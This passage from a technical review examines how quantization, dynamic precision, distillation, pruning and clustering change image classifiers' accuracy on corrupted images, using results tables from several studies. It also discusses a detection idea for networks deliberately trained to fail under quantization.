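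The DeiT in the table's first row appears to be the Maryland team's DeiT-small, as its full-precision accuracy is nearly the same. With four-bit weights, it lost 5.0 points of accuracy in one study and 0.9 in the other. The 8-bit activations cannot account for the difference, because the model lost less than 0.1 points when both weights and activations had 8 bits. Knowing that a network has four-bit weights is therefore of rather little use without knowing how they were rounded.

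### Corrupted accuracy at each precision

In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) measured both clean and corrupted accuracy for one quantized transformer, ViT-base, which is about four times the size of DeiT-small. They used 5,000 images and all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. The third row applies the line fitted to ResNets, again as a rough guide.

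| Bits for weights and activations | 32 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.3% | 84.1% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 76.8% |
| Corrupted | 55.6% | 54.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 28.4% |
| Corrupted, predicted from clean | – | 55.2% | 52.4% | 52.8% | 42.2% |

The unexplained loss grows from about 1 point at 8 bits to 14 points at 3 bits, whereas in the benchmark of retrained networks it was about the same at every precision. These networks were not retrained, so the growing loss is good evidence that coarse rounding itself disproportionately harms performance on corrupted images.

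The 6-bit figure is misleading because it comes from the older of two methods. Cha's team used PTQ4ViT at 8 and 6 bits and the newer AdaLog at 4 and 3. When they ran both methods at every precision, AdaLog at 6 bits scored 54.8% on corrupted images, within a point of full precision and 7 points above PTQ4ViT. At 4 bits, PTQ4ViT scored only 18.9%. With AdaLog, serious damage begins somewhere between 6 and 4 bits.

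Most of the accuracy loss at 4 bits comes from quantizing the activations. With AdaLog, ViT-base scored 53.9% on corrupted images with 8-bit weights and activations, and 54.1% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. With both at 4 bits, it scored 47.3%. This result is more encouraging for 4-bit weights than the Maryland team's. The AdaLog test used a larger network, a different rounding method and an average over all corruptions rather than just the worst four, and each could have contributed to the difference.

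Noise was the main weakness, as in Google's pruned ResNet-50. When precision dropped from 8 bits to 4, ViT-base's accuracy fell by an average of 11.0 points on the three types of noise and 6.1 on the other twelve corruptions. At 3 bits, its accuracy was 13.9% on noisy images, down from 56.3% at 8 bits, but still 63.8% on brightened images.

### Smaller margins, not more clipping

Cha's team found no more clipping on corrupted images than on clean ones at the inputs to the quantizers in the last four of the transformer's 12 blocks. At 4 bits, the quantizers clipped 0.90% of activations on clean images and 0.82% on corrupted ones. The size of the rounding error also changed little, by between −3.2% and +2.2% depending on the precision.

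Predictions on corrupted images could tolerate less error. In the full-precision network, the winning category's lead over its nearest rival fell from 3.78 on clean images to 2.05 on corrupted ones. Rounding that shifts two categories' scores relative to each other by 2.5 could therefore overturn a lead of 2.05, but not one of 3.78. Rounding to 4 bits made correct predictions wrong on 3.2% of clean images and 11.9% of corrupted ones, and rounding to 3 bits did so on 10.2% and 29.7%.

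This is the most convincing explanation so far for disproportionate losses under quantization, because Cha and colleagues measured each part of it. It should also apply beyond quantization, since any small change to the weights, including pruning, would change more predictions when the margins are small. It does not by itself explain why accuracy falls most on noisy images, which would require the margins and errors for each corruption separately.

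The fixed range can still reduce a channel's precision on corrupted images. All the channels in a layer share one quantizer with a single step size Δ, so the number of levels a channel uses is proportional to σ/Δ, where σ is the spread of its activations. If a corruption halves the spread, the channel uses half as many levels and effectively loses one bit. Floating-point arithmetic avoids this loss because its precision scales with the size of the number. Cha's team found that about a fifth of the channels lost at least half a bit on corrupted images. If one of those channels had used 40 levels on clean images, it would use 28 or fewer on corrupted ones.

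Choosing calibration images more carefully may do little to avoid the mismatch. *Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization* (2023) found that the choice makes little difference as long as the images are natural. Photographs unlike ImageNet's worked about as well as ImageNet's own, though handwritten digits and white noise caused large losses with 4-bit weights and activations. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) also varied the calibration data in *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, but they judged most existing methods unreliable on the worst-performing groups of images.

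### Choosing the precision for each image

Dynamic quantization resets the activations' range for each image, which removes the mismatch with clean calibration data. Some versions also adjust the number of bits for each layer. Frank and Ardis (2025) studied how badly dynamic quantization can fail in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*. They trained a classifier of cat and dog breeds together with a small second network, called the policy, that sets the number of bits for each layer's activations based on the image.

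They did this twice, once rewarding the pair for keeping the original predictions and once for changing them. Both classifiers had to stay accurate at full precision, and both policies had to use the same total number of bits. The results below are for one pair of ResNet-18s, with an average of roughly 6.5 bits per layer.

| ResNet-18 | Full precision | Bits set by the protective policy | Bits set by the harmful policy | Bits set at random |
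|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to withstand quantization | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| Trained to fail | 88.1% | 87.1% | 63.7% | 82.5% |

The two networks are almost indistinguishable at full precision, but one loses 24 points when quantized. The failure occurs only when both the network and the policy have been trained to produce it. When the harmful policy was applied to the ordinary ResNet-18 from which both networks started, the score fell only from 88.0% to 87.7%. The experiment shows that such failures can exist, but it gives no reason to expect them in a network that nobody trained to fail. The result matters most to people who deploy models from suppliers they do not trust.

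Testing a network on corrupted images before quantization might reveal that it was trained to fail. The network trained this way was slightly less accurate than its counterpart under many kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and JPEG compression. The differences were small and came from a single pair of networks, so the test needs more study before it can be used.

### Recalibrating while the network runs

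Another approach is to adjust the quantized network to whatever images it is currently receiving, without labels. The usual methods compute gradients, which need much more memory than classification does and which rounding blocks anyway. Deng and colleagues estimate the gradient from two ordinary runs of the network. They shift its adjustable parameters θ by a small random amount cε, see how the loss changes, and take

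gᵢ = [L(θ + cε) − L(θ)] / (c · εᵢ)

as the slope for parameter i. A single estimate of this kind is very noisy, so their method also stores what it learned under earlier conditions and reuses it when they return.

Cha's team instead correct the activations directly, just before the quantizers in the last four blocks. For each channel they record the mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ on clean images, and keep running averages μ and σ for the images now arriving. An activation x becomes

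x′ = ½ · x + ½ · [(x − μ) · σ₀/σ + μ₀].

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and spread 1 on clean images, and mean 0.6 and spread 0.5 in fog. An activation of 0.1 is then one spread below the foggy mean. The full correction would move it to −1.0, but the formula moves it halfway, to −0.45. The features entering the final layer get a similar correction at full strength.

| Bits | Corrupted, before | Corrupted, after | Gain | Gain beyond that at full precision |
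|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 55.6% | 59.4% | 3.8 | – |
| 8 | 54.4% | 60.4% | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 47.7% | 54.4% | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 47.3% | 53.6% | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 36.0% | 7.6 | 3.8 |

The first row is the control that the Maryland study lacked. It shows that recalibration gives the full-precision network at least half the gain it gives at each lower precision. Compared with a full-precision network that is also recalibrated, recalibration recovers 2.5 of the 8.3 points lost at 4 bits and 3.8 of the 27.2 points lost at 3 bits.

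That remainder does seem specific to quantization. When Cha's team applied the block corrections just before the quantizers, accuracy at 3 bits was 35.3%. Applying them just after the quantizers gave 28.0%, slightly worse than no correction. Rescaling cannot separate two values once rounding has merged them.

Recalibration helped least where quantization had done the most damage. At 4 bits, it raised accuracy by 16.0 points on contrast and 16.8 on elastic distortion, but by only 2.2 on the three noises. The Maryland adapter showed the same pattern. A fixed correction can largely reverse a contrast change because the change alters many activations in a consistent way, but rescaling a channel can't remove noise, which differs from pixel to pixel.

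At 6 bits, Deng's method reached 51.4% in Cha's tests, compared with 54.4% for recalibration, and took about twice as long per image. Recalibration also worked when images arrived one at a time (54.3%), unlike the gated ensembles of pruned networks, which need a hundred similar images at once. In the main tests, the researchers cleared the running averages before each new corruption, but a robot would not be told when to do this. When the averages instead gave gradually less weight to older images and were never reset, accuracy over ten passes through the 15 corruptions was 53.9%. The resets therefore matter little when each condition lasts for thousands of images, though conditions that changed every few frames would be harder to handle.

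The correction changed accuracy on clean images by only −0.4 to +0.1 points. It added 7% to the running time on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer of the sort used in robots, but Cha and colleagues have not yet built a version that runs in true integer arithmetic.

The correction also helped a 6-bit ResNet-50, this time with the convolutional layers quantized. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 30.1% to 31.4% with the setting chosen for transformers, and to 33.9% with a gentler setting chosen on those same images.

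## Whether a distilled student inherits its teacher's robustness

Pruned and quantized networks start from the original network's trained weights. A distilled student usually has none of its teacher's weights, so there is even less reason to expect it to handle fog or noise as the teacher does. Whether the student counts as robust also depends on the baseline, which could be its teacher, the same small network trained without a teacher, or a larger network pruned to the same size.

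### The student and its teacher

There is little direct evidence on corrupted images, but two studies of other changes in images include the teachers' scores. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) distilled ResNet-50 teachers into ResNet-18 students. For three of its datasets, it trained the networks on pictures in several styles, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested them on a style left out of training. *CLIP-RD* (Chung, Jang and colleagues, 2026) distilled a large CLIP model into one about a third of its size. The last column shows how much distillation closed the gap between the teacher and the student trained alone, as a share of that gap.

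| Test images | Teacher | Student trained alone | Distilled student | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (7 categories) | 82.6% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 78% |
| OfficeHome (65 categories) | 70.7% | 63.5% | 65.4% | 27% |
| DomainNet (345 categories) | 38.8% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 70% |
| CLIP, ordinary ImageNet | 72.8% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 58% |
| CLIP, ImageNetV2 | 65.5% | 31.1% | 49.4% | 53% |
| CLIP, artistic renditions | 84.7% | 46.8% | 71.8% | 66% |
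| CLIP, sketches | 59.6% | 24.5% | 44.8% | 58% |

The distilled students did better than students trained alone but never as well as their teachers. For the CLIP student, distillation closed about as much of the gap with the teacher on unusual images as on ordinary ones, so its robustness improved roughly in proportion to its accuracy. When tested on sketches instead of ordinary photographs, the teacher lost 18% of its accuracy, the distilled student 22% and the student trained alone 31%.

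Much of the CLIP student's gain probably comes from the teacher's training data. The teacher was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, while both versions of the student were trained on about 9 million. When Chung and colleagues used a teacher trained on the smaller collection, the gains were much smaller. The accuracy of MobileViT-S, a compact student, rose from 19.3% to 23.6% on sketches. Another student, Swin-T, reached 27.9%, above its teacher's 24.5%.

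A student can also share its teacher's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the label, then reversed the colours in the test set. Random guessing between the two categories would score 50%. The teacher scored 11.9%, the student trained without the teacher 11.0% and the distilled student 12.9%, so all three had evidently learned to rely on colour. Distillation did not correct this because the teacher's answers on the training images agreed with the misleading cue.

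### The same small network with and without a teacher

*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (Raza, Tariq and Son, 2026) gives the clearest comparison on corrupted images. It reports mCE on CIFAR-100-C, at the highest severity, for six small networks trained on CIFAR-100 with and without a teacher. The last column is for students that imitated a checkpoint saved early in the teacher's training instead of the finished teacher. Each mCE is an average over three runs.

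| Teacher → student | Clean accuracy, alone → distilled | mCE, alone | mCE, distilled | mCE, early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 78.8% → 80.2% | 87.0 | 86.2 | 90.9 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 73.3% → 74.7% | 95.9 | 93.7 | 99.1 |
| ResNet-32×4 → ResNet-8×4 | 71.9% → 73.3% | 99.6 | 98.1 | 96.6 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-40-1 | 71.5% → 73.4% | 93.7 | 92.2 | 98.7 |
| VGG-13 → VGG-8 | 71.1% → 73.7% | 87.0 | 85.6 | 90.0 |
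| WRN-40-2 → ShuffleNet-V2 | 63.3% → 66.7% | 88.5 | 86.9 | 92.2 |

Plain distillation lowered mCE for all six students, but only by 0.8 to 2.2 points. It cut errors on clean images by 5% to 9% and errors on corrupted images by about 1% to 2%.

That improvement is smaller than the students' higher clean accuracy would normally bring. Suppose each student classified 35% of these heavily corrupted images correctly when trained alone. The line fitted earlier to ordinary ResNets would then predict gains of about 1.8 to 4 points from the higher clean accuracy, but the fall in mCE corresponds to gains of only about 0.6 to 1.5 points. This comparison is rough because the line was fitted to ImageNet results averaged over all severities. Still, it suggests that plain distillation made these students more accurate on corrupted images while slightly lowering their effective robustness.

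Five of the six students did worse on corrupted images after imitating an early checkpoint than after training without a teacher. Clean accuracy also fell, as might be expected with a less accurate teacher, but for WRN-40-1 it was only 0.8 points lower than without a teacher, while mCE was 5 points higher. Raza and colleagues attribute this to networks relying on textures and background cues early in training, which a student learns to do too when it imitates an early checkpoint. ResNet-8×4 was the exception, with its lowest mCE after imitating the early checkpoint. The researchers suggest that a student this small needs these cues.

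In the *ShiftKD* benchmark, students trained alone averaged 53.8% accuracy over five datasets, and plain distillation raised this to 56.3%. None of 15 more elaborate distillation methods did noticeably better, and three that match internal features or relations between images fell below 52%, worse than no distillation.

### Distilled and pruned networks of the same size

Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, compared distillation directly with pruning. They used Office-31 instead of ImageNet-C. It has about 4,100 pictures of 31 kinds of office object, which come from Amazon product pages, a DSLR camera and a webcam. They trained each network on pictures from one source and tested it on another, which gives six tests. They also tested the networks against adversarial attacks.

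All the compressed networks in the table have 11.2 million weights, the same as a ResNet-18. The last two columns show results for the test most like image corruption, in which networks trained on sharp DSLR pictures classified noisy, low-resolution webcam pictures.

| Larger network | Distilled, six-test average | Pruned, six-test average | Distilled, DSLR to webcam | Pruned, DSLR to webcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
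| ResNet-34 | 70.25% | 62.65% | 95.47% | 89.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.58% | 61.79% | 95.47% | 85.28% |
| ResNet-101 | – | 51.00% | – | 84.65% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.05% | 41.80% | 95.85% | 57.11% |

The distilled networks did much better than the pruned ones, and the pruned ones got worse as the starting network got larger. This decline was steeper among networks pruned to 4.5 million weights, where one cut from a ResNet-18 averaged 66.2% and one cut from a ResNet-152 averaged 20.1%. Shen and colleagues therefore advise starting from a smaller network when pruning to a given size. But the ResNet-152 had to lose 92% of its weights to reach that size and the ResNet-18 only 60%, so the result doesn't show that large networks are more fragile when they lose the same share.

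A ResNet-18 trained without a teacher or pruning averaged 68.76%. Distillation changed that average by between −0.2 and +1.5 points, so the small network already had nearly all of distillation's lead over pruning without a teacher. On the webcam test, however, distillation added about 3 points to the ResNet-18's 92.70%. At that size, the study is better evidence against heavy filter pruning than for distillation.

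The students and the pruned networks also had different starting points. The students began with weights trained on ImageNet. The pruned networks probably didn't start from random weights, although the paper describes them as "re-trained from scratch". A lightly pruned ResNet-50 reached 92% on held-back Amazon pictures, which random starting weights would hardly allow with about 2,600 training images. But heavy pruning must have destroyed much of what the networks had learned from ImageNet.

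With lighter pruning, the ranking reversed. A ResNet-50 with a tenth of its weights removed averaged 75.98%, compared with 71.24% for a distilled ResNet-34 of the same size. The study's general conclusion that distilled networks are more robust than pruned ones therefore holds only when pruning removes a large share of the weights.

Eight-bit quantization did better than either, reducing accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures by an average of 1.2 points. An 8-bit ResNet-50 trained on Amazon pictures classified 71.5% of the webcam images correctly and took up 23 megabytes. The 32-bit ResNet-18 distilled from a ResNet-50 classified 58.0% correctly and took up about 43 megabytes.

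Distillation had a larger advantage under the attacks. One attack repeatedly adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the network makes a mistake. It resembles the impulse noise in ImageNet-C and does not use the network's gradient, so gradient masking cannot explain a good result. Under the heavy version of this attack, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 31.7% accuracy, the distilled ones scored 49.1% to 61.6%, and pruned networks of the same size scored 7.1% to 40.9%. Each score comes from fewer than 300 images, but the differences are large. These results are the study's best evidence that a teacher can make a small network more resistant to noise.

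### What clean images leave undetermined

The uneven results make sense, because a student can agree with its teacher on every clean image and still behave differently on corrupted ones. A linear classifier shows why. Let the teacher's score for a category be w · x, where x is the image and w the weights. Give the student the weights w + v, where v · x = 0 for every clean training image. The two scores are then identical throughout training. If a corruption adds δ to the image, the difference between them becomes

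(w + v) · (x + δ) − w · (x + δ) = v · δ.

Nothing in the clean training set restricts v · δ, so it can be large.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, one for its outline and one for its texture, which are always equal in clean images. The teacher's score is the outline number, and the student's is the texture number. Both models give the clean image (2, 2) a score of 2. If noise lowers the texture number by 3, the image becomes (2, −1), and the teacher's score is still 2 but the student's is −1. Raising the distillation temperature would not have exposed this difference, because it only adds detail about the teacher's outputs on the same clean images.

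Nonlinear students can also score alike on one kind of picture and differently on another. Shen's team distilled three ResNet-18 students, each from a different teacher, on Amazon pictures. The students scored between 90.0% and 90.4% on held-out Amazon pictures, but between 58.0% and 62.5% on webcam pictures. A ResNet-18 trained without a teacher scored 64.2% on the webcam pictures, higher than all three students. The student that scored 62.5% learned from a ResNet-34, which was the worst teacher on the webcam pictures at 67.8%. The ResNet-152 teacher scored 75.0% on them, and its student scored 58.5%.

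In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) used the KL divergence to measure disagreement between teacher and student. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, two students with different teachers followed them almost equally closely, with divergences of 0.039 and 0.040. On images made by blending two photographs, the divergences were 0.320 and 0.821, even though both students had trained on images of this kind. Close agreement on ordinary images therefore did not predict how far the students would depart from their teachers on blended ones.

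Showing corrupted images to both networks during distillation would remove some of this freedom. In the linear example, agreement on both x and x + δ requires v · δ to be zero. But the student would then copy the teacher's output on a foggy picture, so the teacher has to classify that picture correctly. Two experiments help to separate the effect of the training images from that of the teacher's robustness. One used robust teachers with clean images, and the other used ordinary teachers with altered images.

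### Robust teachers and clean images

In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained teachers on images with the 15 standard corruptions, then tried to transfer their robustness to students that saw only clean images. The teachers had learned a simpler dataset than the students, such as CIFAR-10 instead of CIFAR-100. The experiment tests whether a student can become robust without seeing a corrupted image, but it is not a compression experiment, because the aim was to transfer robustness between tasks, sometimes to students much larger than the teacher.

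Since the two networks had different categories, the student could not copy the teacher's answers. It copied which images the teacher treats as similar. For a batch of images, let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity between the teacher's internal features for images i and j, and Lᵢⱼ the same for the student. After centring the features, the match between the two tables is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

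with all sums over pairs of images. CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, is 1 when the two tables are proportional. The student first trains normally, then continues training to minimise

α · (classification loss) + (1 − α) · (1 − CKA).

Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested the students on clean images and on the benchmark's four extra corruptions, which neither the teachers nor the students had been trained on. The table gives the results for robust CIFAR-10 teachers and CIFAR-100 students, averaged over three runs. "Feature copying" trains the student to reproduce the teacher's feature values at the same layer instead of the similarities.

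| Student | Clean and corrupted, before | After feature copying | After BIRD | Clean only, before → after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 51.3% | 51.5% | 54.8% | 74.3% → 71.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 52.0% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 76.0% → 73.9% |
| DenseNet-169 | 54.5% | 54.9% | 59.0% | 78.2% → 75.5% |

The students became more accurate overall even though they became less accurate on clean images, so higher clean accuracy cannot explain the improvement. On average, they closed about a third of the gap to students trained directly on corrupted images. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 categories, students closed 16% of the gap with CIFAR-10 teachers and 23% with CIFAR-100 teachers. Training directly on corrupted images therefore works much better where it is possible.

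The four test corruptions also closely resemble the ones the teachers trained on. Speckle noise is similar to the other noises and Gaussian blur is similar to defocus blur, the same kind of overlap that weakened the MIT team's augmentation test. The gains might be smaller for a corruption unlike any in the teacher's training.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested what makes a good teacher by training 144 teachers on randomly chosen sets of corruptions and pairing each with ResNet-50 students on three datasets. They scored each teacher on how well its features predicted the right category in corrupted images. This score alone explained over half of the variation in how much robustness the students gained. Adding two measures of how useful the features were for the student's own task raised the figure to 74–86%. Some of the variation came from AlexNet teachers, which were weak in every respect and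 often failed to help, but robustness mattered more than any other single property of a teacher.

### Altered images and ordinary teachers

Medina and colleagues trained their teachers in the usual way and applied mixup only when training the student, blending each pair of images in a proportion drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The teacher classified the blend, and on CIFAR-100 the student learned only from the teacher's softened outputs, without the true labels. The student was a small version of MobileNetV2 with 2.6 million weights.

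The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on six types of corruption, averaged over five severities. The last three columns show students of three teachers, ordered by the teachers' clean accuracy.

| Test images | No teacher | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ResNet152V2 | ConvNeXt-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.1% | 81.1% | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 15.4% | 20.9% | 24.7% | 22.2% |
| Motion blur | 60.1% | 63.8% | 66.4% | 71.1% |
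| Fog | 69.0% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 79.9% |
| JPEG compression | 52.1% | 52.7% | 58.2% | 56.3% |
| Contrast | 60.8% | 71.0% | 69.8% | 79.8% |
| Pixelation | 52.9% | 48.2% | 52.4% | – |

The table omits ConvNeXt-Large's pixelation score because the published figures exactly match a fourth student's at four of the five severities, which suggests a copying error.

The student distilled from ConvNeXt-Tiny is the most informative, because its clean accuracy equals that of the student with no teacher. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 3.1 points higher on average, so its effective robustness was higher too. It gained 10.3 points on contrast but lost 4.7 on pixelation. With the other teachers, the gains on fog and contrast were also large, and pixelation was again the exception. At the highest severity, every distilled student was less accurate on pixelated images than the student with no teacher.

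Medina's team attribute the pattern to training on the blended images, which makes the student respond smoothly as one picture fades into another. The explanation fits contrast well, because lowering a picture's contrast amounts to blending it with flat grey, and fog blends it with a pale haze. Pixelation replaces small regions with uniform blocks, which looks nothing like a blend. The explanation fits noise less well. The researchers describe the gains on noise as small, but ResNet152V2's student gained 9.3 points on noise, slightly more than on contrast.

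The teacher's contribution to this is harder to determine. The paper is inconsistent about whether the student with no teacher was trained with mixup. If it wasn't, mixup alone could account for an average gain of 3.1 points, which is what Wu's team found on CIFAR-100-C when they added it to an ordinary dense network. The differences between the distilled students are more reliable evidence of a teacher's influence, because those students all trained with mixup. ConvNeXt-Large's student beat ConvNeXt-Tiny's by 7.9 points on foggy images and by 5.2 on clean ones.

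### Matching internal features

Matching a teacher's internal features gives the student many more numbers to reproduce per image than matching its category scores does, which should leave less room for differences like v. In practice, the result depends heavily on which features are matched. Zhang and colleagues added a feature-matching term at each of four depths of the network and tested the students on PACS. Plain distillation averaged 81.1% accuracy. Matching the deepest of the four layers raised this to 82.1%, with most of the gain on sketches, but matching any of the other three lowered it to between 71.7% and 75.7%. Early layers mainly represent textures and edges, which differ between a photograph and a cartoon, so a student that reproduces them may learn features that work poorly on an unfamiliar style.

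Raza and colleagues tried to teach the student what to avoid. Their method compares the features of the teacher's early checkpoint with those of the finished teacher,

Δh(x) = h_early(x) − h_final(x),

and treats the directions in which the two differ most as likely shortcuts. One penalty discourages the student's features from pointing in the four strongest of these directions. Another loss pulls the features towards the finished teacher's and away from the early checkpoint's. Compared with plain distillation, this lowered mCE for five of the six students, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and raised it by 0.5 for WRN-16-2. The gains are small beside the damage done by imitating the early checkpoint, so avoiding those directions seems to add little once the student has a fully trained teacher.

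Chung's team compared their method for CLIP models with CLIP-KD, an earlier method that already matches features and some image-caption similarities. Matching further similarities between the teacher's and student's features raised accuracy by 1.8 points on ordinary ImageNet and 1.3 points on sketches. It also reduced errors on ImageNet-C, but the researchers report those errors only relative to CLIP-KD's, so these results do not show how close the student came to its teacher on corrupted images.

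A more accurate teacher does not guarantee a more robust student. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their ResNet-50 teacher (82.6% accuracy on PACS) with a larger ResNeXt (83.3%), the student's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.8%.

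## Combined compression with a standard toolkit for edge devices

Developers who put a classifier on a phone often apply several compression methods in sequence, using the tools their software provides. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tested such combinations with TensorFlow and LiteRT, Google's software for running networks on small devices. The researchers concluded that compression generally preserves or improves robustness to corrupted images. Many of their compressed networks made fewer mistakes on these images, but extra training could explain most of the improvement.

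### Fifteen configurations

The team adapted ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 networks to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then applied 50% pruning, weight clustering, 8-bit PTQ and QAT, alone and in combination, which gave 15 configurations for each network.

Weight clustering, also called weight sharing, sorts a layer's weights into groups of similar value and gives every weight in a group the same value. With the 16 groups used here, the file stores only a 4-bit group number for each weight and a list of the 16 shared values. A layer with a million weights takes up about 0.5 megabytes instead of 4. Four-bit quantization also allows 16 values but usually spaces them evenly, while clustering can put more of them where most of the weights lie. When the team combined methods, each later step preserved the zeros or shared values from the earlier ones.

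Da Silva's team calculated mCE relative to each network's uncompressed version, so a score below 100 means the compressed network made fewer errors than the original. On each dataset, 31 of the 45 compressed networks had an mCE of 100 or less.

The best CIFAR-10 result came from a ResNet-50 compressed with pruning, clustering and QAT before conversion to 8-bit integers. Its mCE was 76.7, and its file was 8.1 times smaller. The worst result also came from a ResNet-50, converted to integers after QAT alone. Its mCE was 201.7, meaning it made about twice as many errors as the original.

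To choose among the configurations, the team computed a Pareto front for mCE, clean accuracy and compression ratio. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good on all three measures and better on one. The CIFAR-10 front contained five ResNet-50s and two VGG-19s, and the CIFAR-100 front contained five ResNet-50s and four VGG-19s. Neither front contained a MobileNetV2, which the team attributed to that architecture's already compact design.

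These fronts are a poor basis for choosing a network, because mCE and compression ratio compare each network only with its own original. The VGG-19 compressed with all the methods is on the CIFAR-10 front because its file shrank 9.4-fold, more than any other. It still takes up about 7.7 megabytes and classifies only 74.2% of clean images correctly. The uncompressed MobileNetV2 classifies 90% correctly and takes up 13 megabytes, which the average saving from PTQ would reduce to about 3 megabytes.

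The CIFAR-10 front also omits the MobileNetV2 that has the highest clean accuracy, 94.34%, in the team's list of best results. The most accurate network must be on the front, since no other network can match it on all three measures, so either the list or the front is wrong.

### The effect of extra training

The team lists the uncompressed ResNet-50's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 88%. The best compressed version scored 92.67%. Clean errors fell by 39%, from 12% to 7.33% of images, while errors on corrupted images fell by about 23%. More training might explain the drop in clean errors, since removing weights and rounding the rest would not normally correct so many mistakes.

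Pruning, clustering and QAT all included further training that the uncompressed networks did not get, and those networks may have had room to improve. The ResNet-110 in *Reproducibility Study*, for example, reached 94.29% on CIFAR-10 without pretraining.

On these figures, robustness improved less than expected from the gain in clean accuracy. If the original ResNet-50 classified 70% of the corrupted images correctly, the line fitted earlier to ordinary ResNets would roughly predict that raising clean accuracy from 88% to 92.67% cuts errors on corrupted images by about 37%. The observed cut was 23%.

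The 88% figure for ResNet-50's original accuracy is doubtful. The three uncompressed CIFAR-10 accuracies in the list (88%, 72% and 90%) average 83.3%, but the team's table of averages gives 85.2%. If ResNet-50 accounted for the whole difference, its original accuracy would have been about 93.6%, and compression would have slightly lowered it. The fall in mCE would then reflect a gain in effective robustness.

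The averages across all three networks are safer to use because they come from a single table. On CIFAR-10, 13 of the 15 configurations lowered average mCE, and all 13 lowered average clean error by a larger proportion. Pruning, for example, cut average clean error by 20% and average mCE by 12%. These proportions are approximate, because VGG-19 makes the most mistakes and so has a large influence on average clean error. But they fit the explanation that extra training made the networks more accurate in general.

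To separate the effect of compression from that of the extra training, the team would need to give a copy of each network the same extra training, with the same stopping rules, but without compressing it. If the ResNet-50 copy's mCE also fell to about 77, the training would explain the gain. If it stayed near 100, compression would be the more likely cause. Repeated runs would also help, since each result comes from a single network.

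Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) ran this control for clean accuracy in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*. They pruned a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with learning-rate rewinding, then repeated the whole training schedule without removing any weights. The two procedures gave indistinguishable clean accuracy as long as the pruned network kept more than 1% of its weights.

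When the researchers gave some training images random labels, pruning helped the network avoid fitting the wrong ones. They concluded that both longer training and smaller size contribute to pruning's benefits. Repeating the experiment with corrupted test images would help interpret da Silva's results and the MIT and Livermore results for rewinding.

### Conversion to 8-bit integers

Da Silva's team tested each trained network before and after converting it to 8-bit integers. Both versions had the same training, so comparing them isolates the effect of conversion. The table gives averages for the three architectures.

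| Training before conversion | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | mCE, CIFAR-10 | mCE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85.2% → 84.2% | 100 → 105.5 | 100 → 109.0 |
| Pruning | 88.2% → 87.3% | 88.0 → 94.0 | 98.0 → 105.4 |
| Clustering | 87.6% → 86.6% | 89.6 → 94.4 | 96.5 → 103.6 |
| Pruning and clustering | 87.9% → 87.4% | 88.9 → 92.1 | 97.1 → 102.6 |
| QAT | 88.3% → 73.5% | 88.1 → 141.8 | 94.6 → 117.2 |
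| Pruning and QAT | 88.3% → 88.2% | 88.9 → 88.8 | 97.1 → 97.3 |
| Clustering and QAT | 87.3% → 87.4% | 89.9 → 89.7 | 98.7 → 98.6 |
| Pruning, clustering and QAT | 87.1% → 87.1% | 92.2 → 92.1 | 100.5 → 101.2 |

Without quantization-aware training (QAT), conversion raised mean corruption error (mCE) by 3 to 9 points. It also lowered accuracy on clean images, so the loss was not specific to corrupted ones. Post-training quantization (PTQ) alone, apparently the only configuration without extra training, made all three networks less robust on CIFAR-100.

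QAT is meant to prepare a network for conversion, and it worked almost perfectly when combined with pruning or clustering. The collapse after QAT alone therefore looks more like a conversion fault than a weakness of 8-bit networks, though Da Silva's team did not investigate the cause. The collapse is easy to detect because clean accuracy fell by almost 15 points.

*CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) tested a cucumber detector on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer. Converting the whole network to 8-bit integers with PTQ made it 2.4 times as fast, but it no longer detected anything. This happened because the network's final output contained both box coordinates from 0 to 640 and confidence scores from 0 to 1, and the converter gave them a single scale with a step of 7.71. A confidence of 0.85 is 0.11 of a step, so it rounds to zero.

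At 8 bits, a single step size cannot represent both coordinates up to 640 and a confidence of 0.85. Covering the coordinates with 255 steps requires a step of at least 2.51, but any step above 1.7 rounds the confidence to zero. Leaving the final part of the network unquantized fixed the problem. Developers should therefore test the converted file, preferably on the device, before attributing a failure to bad images.

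### Changes that average accuracy hides

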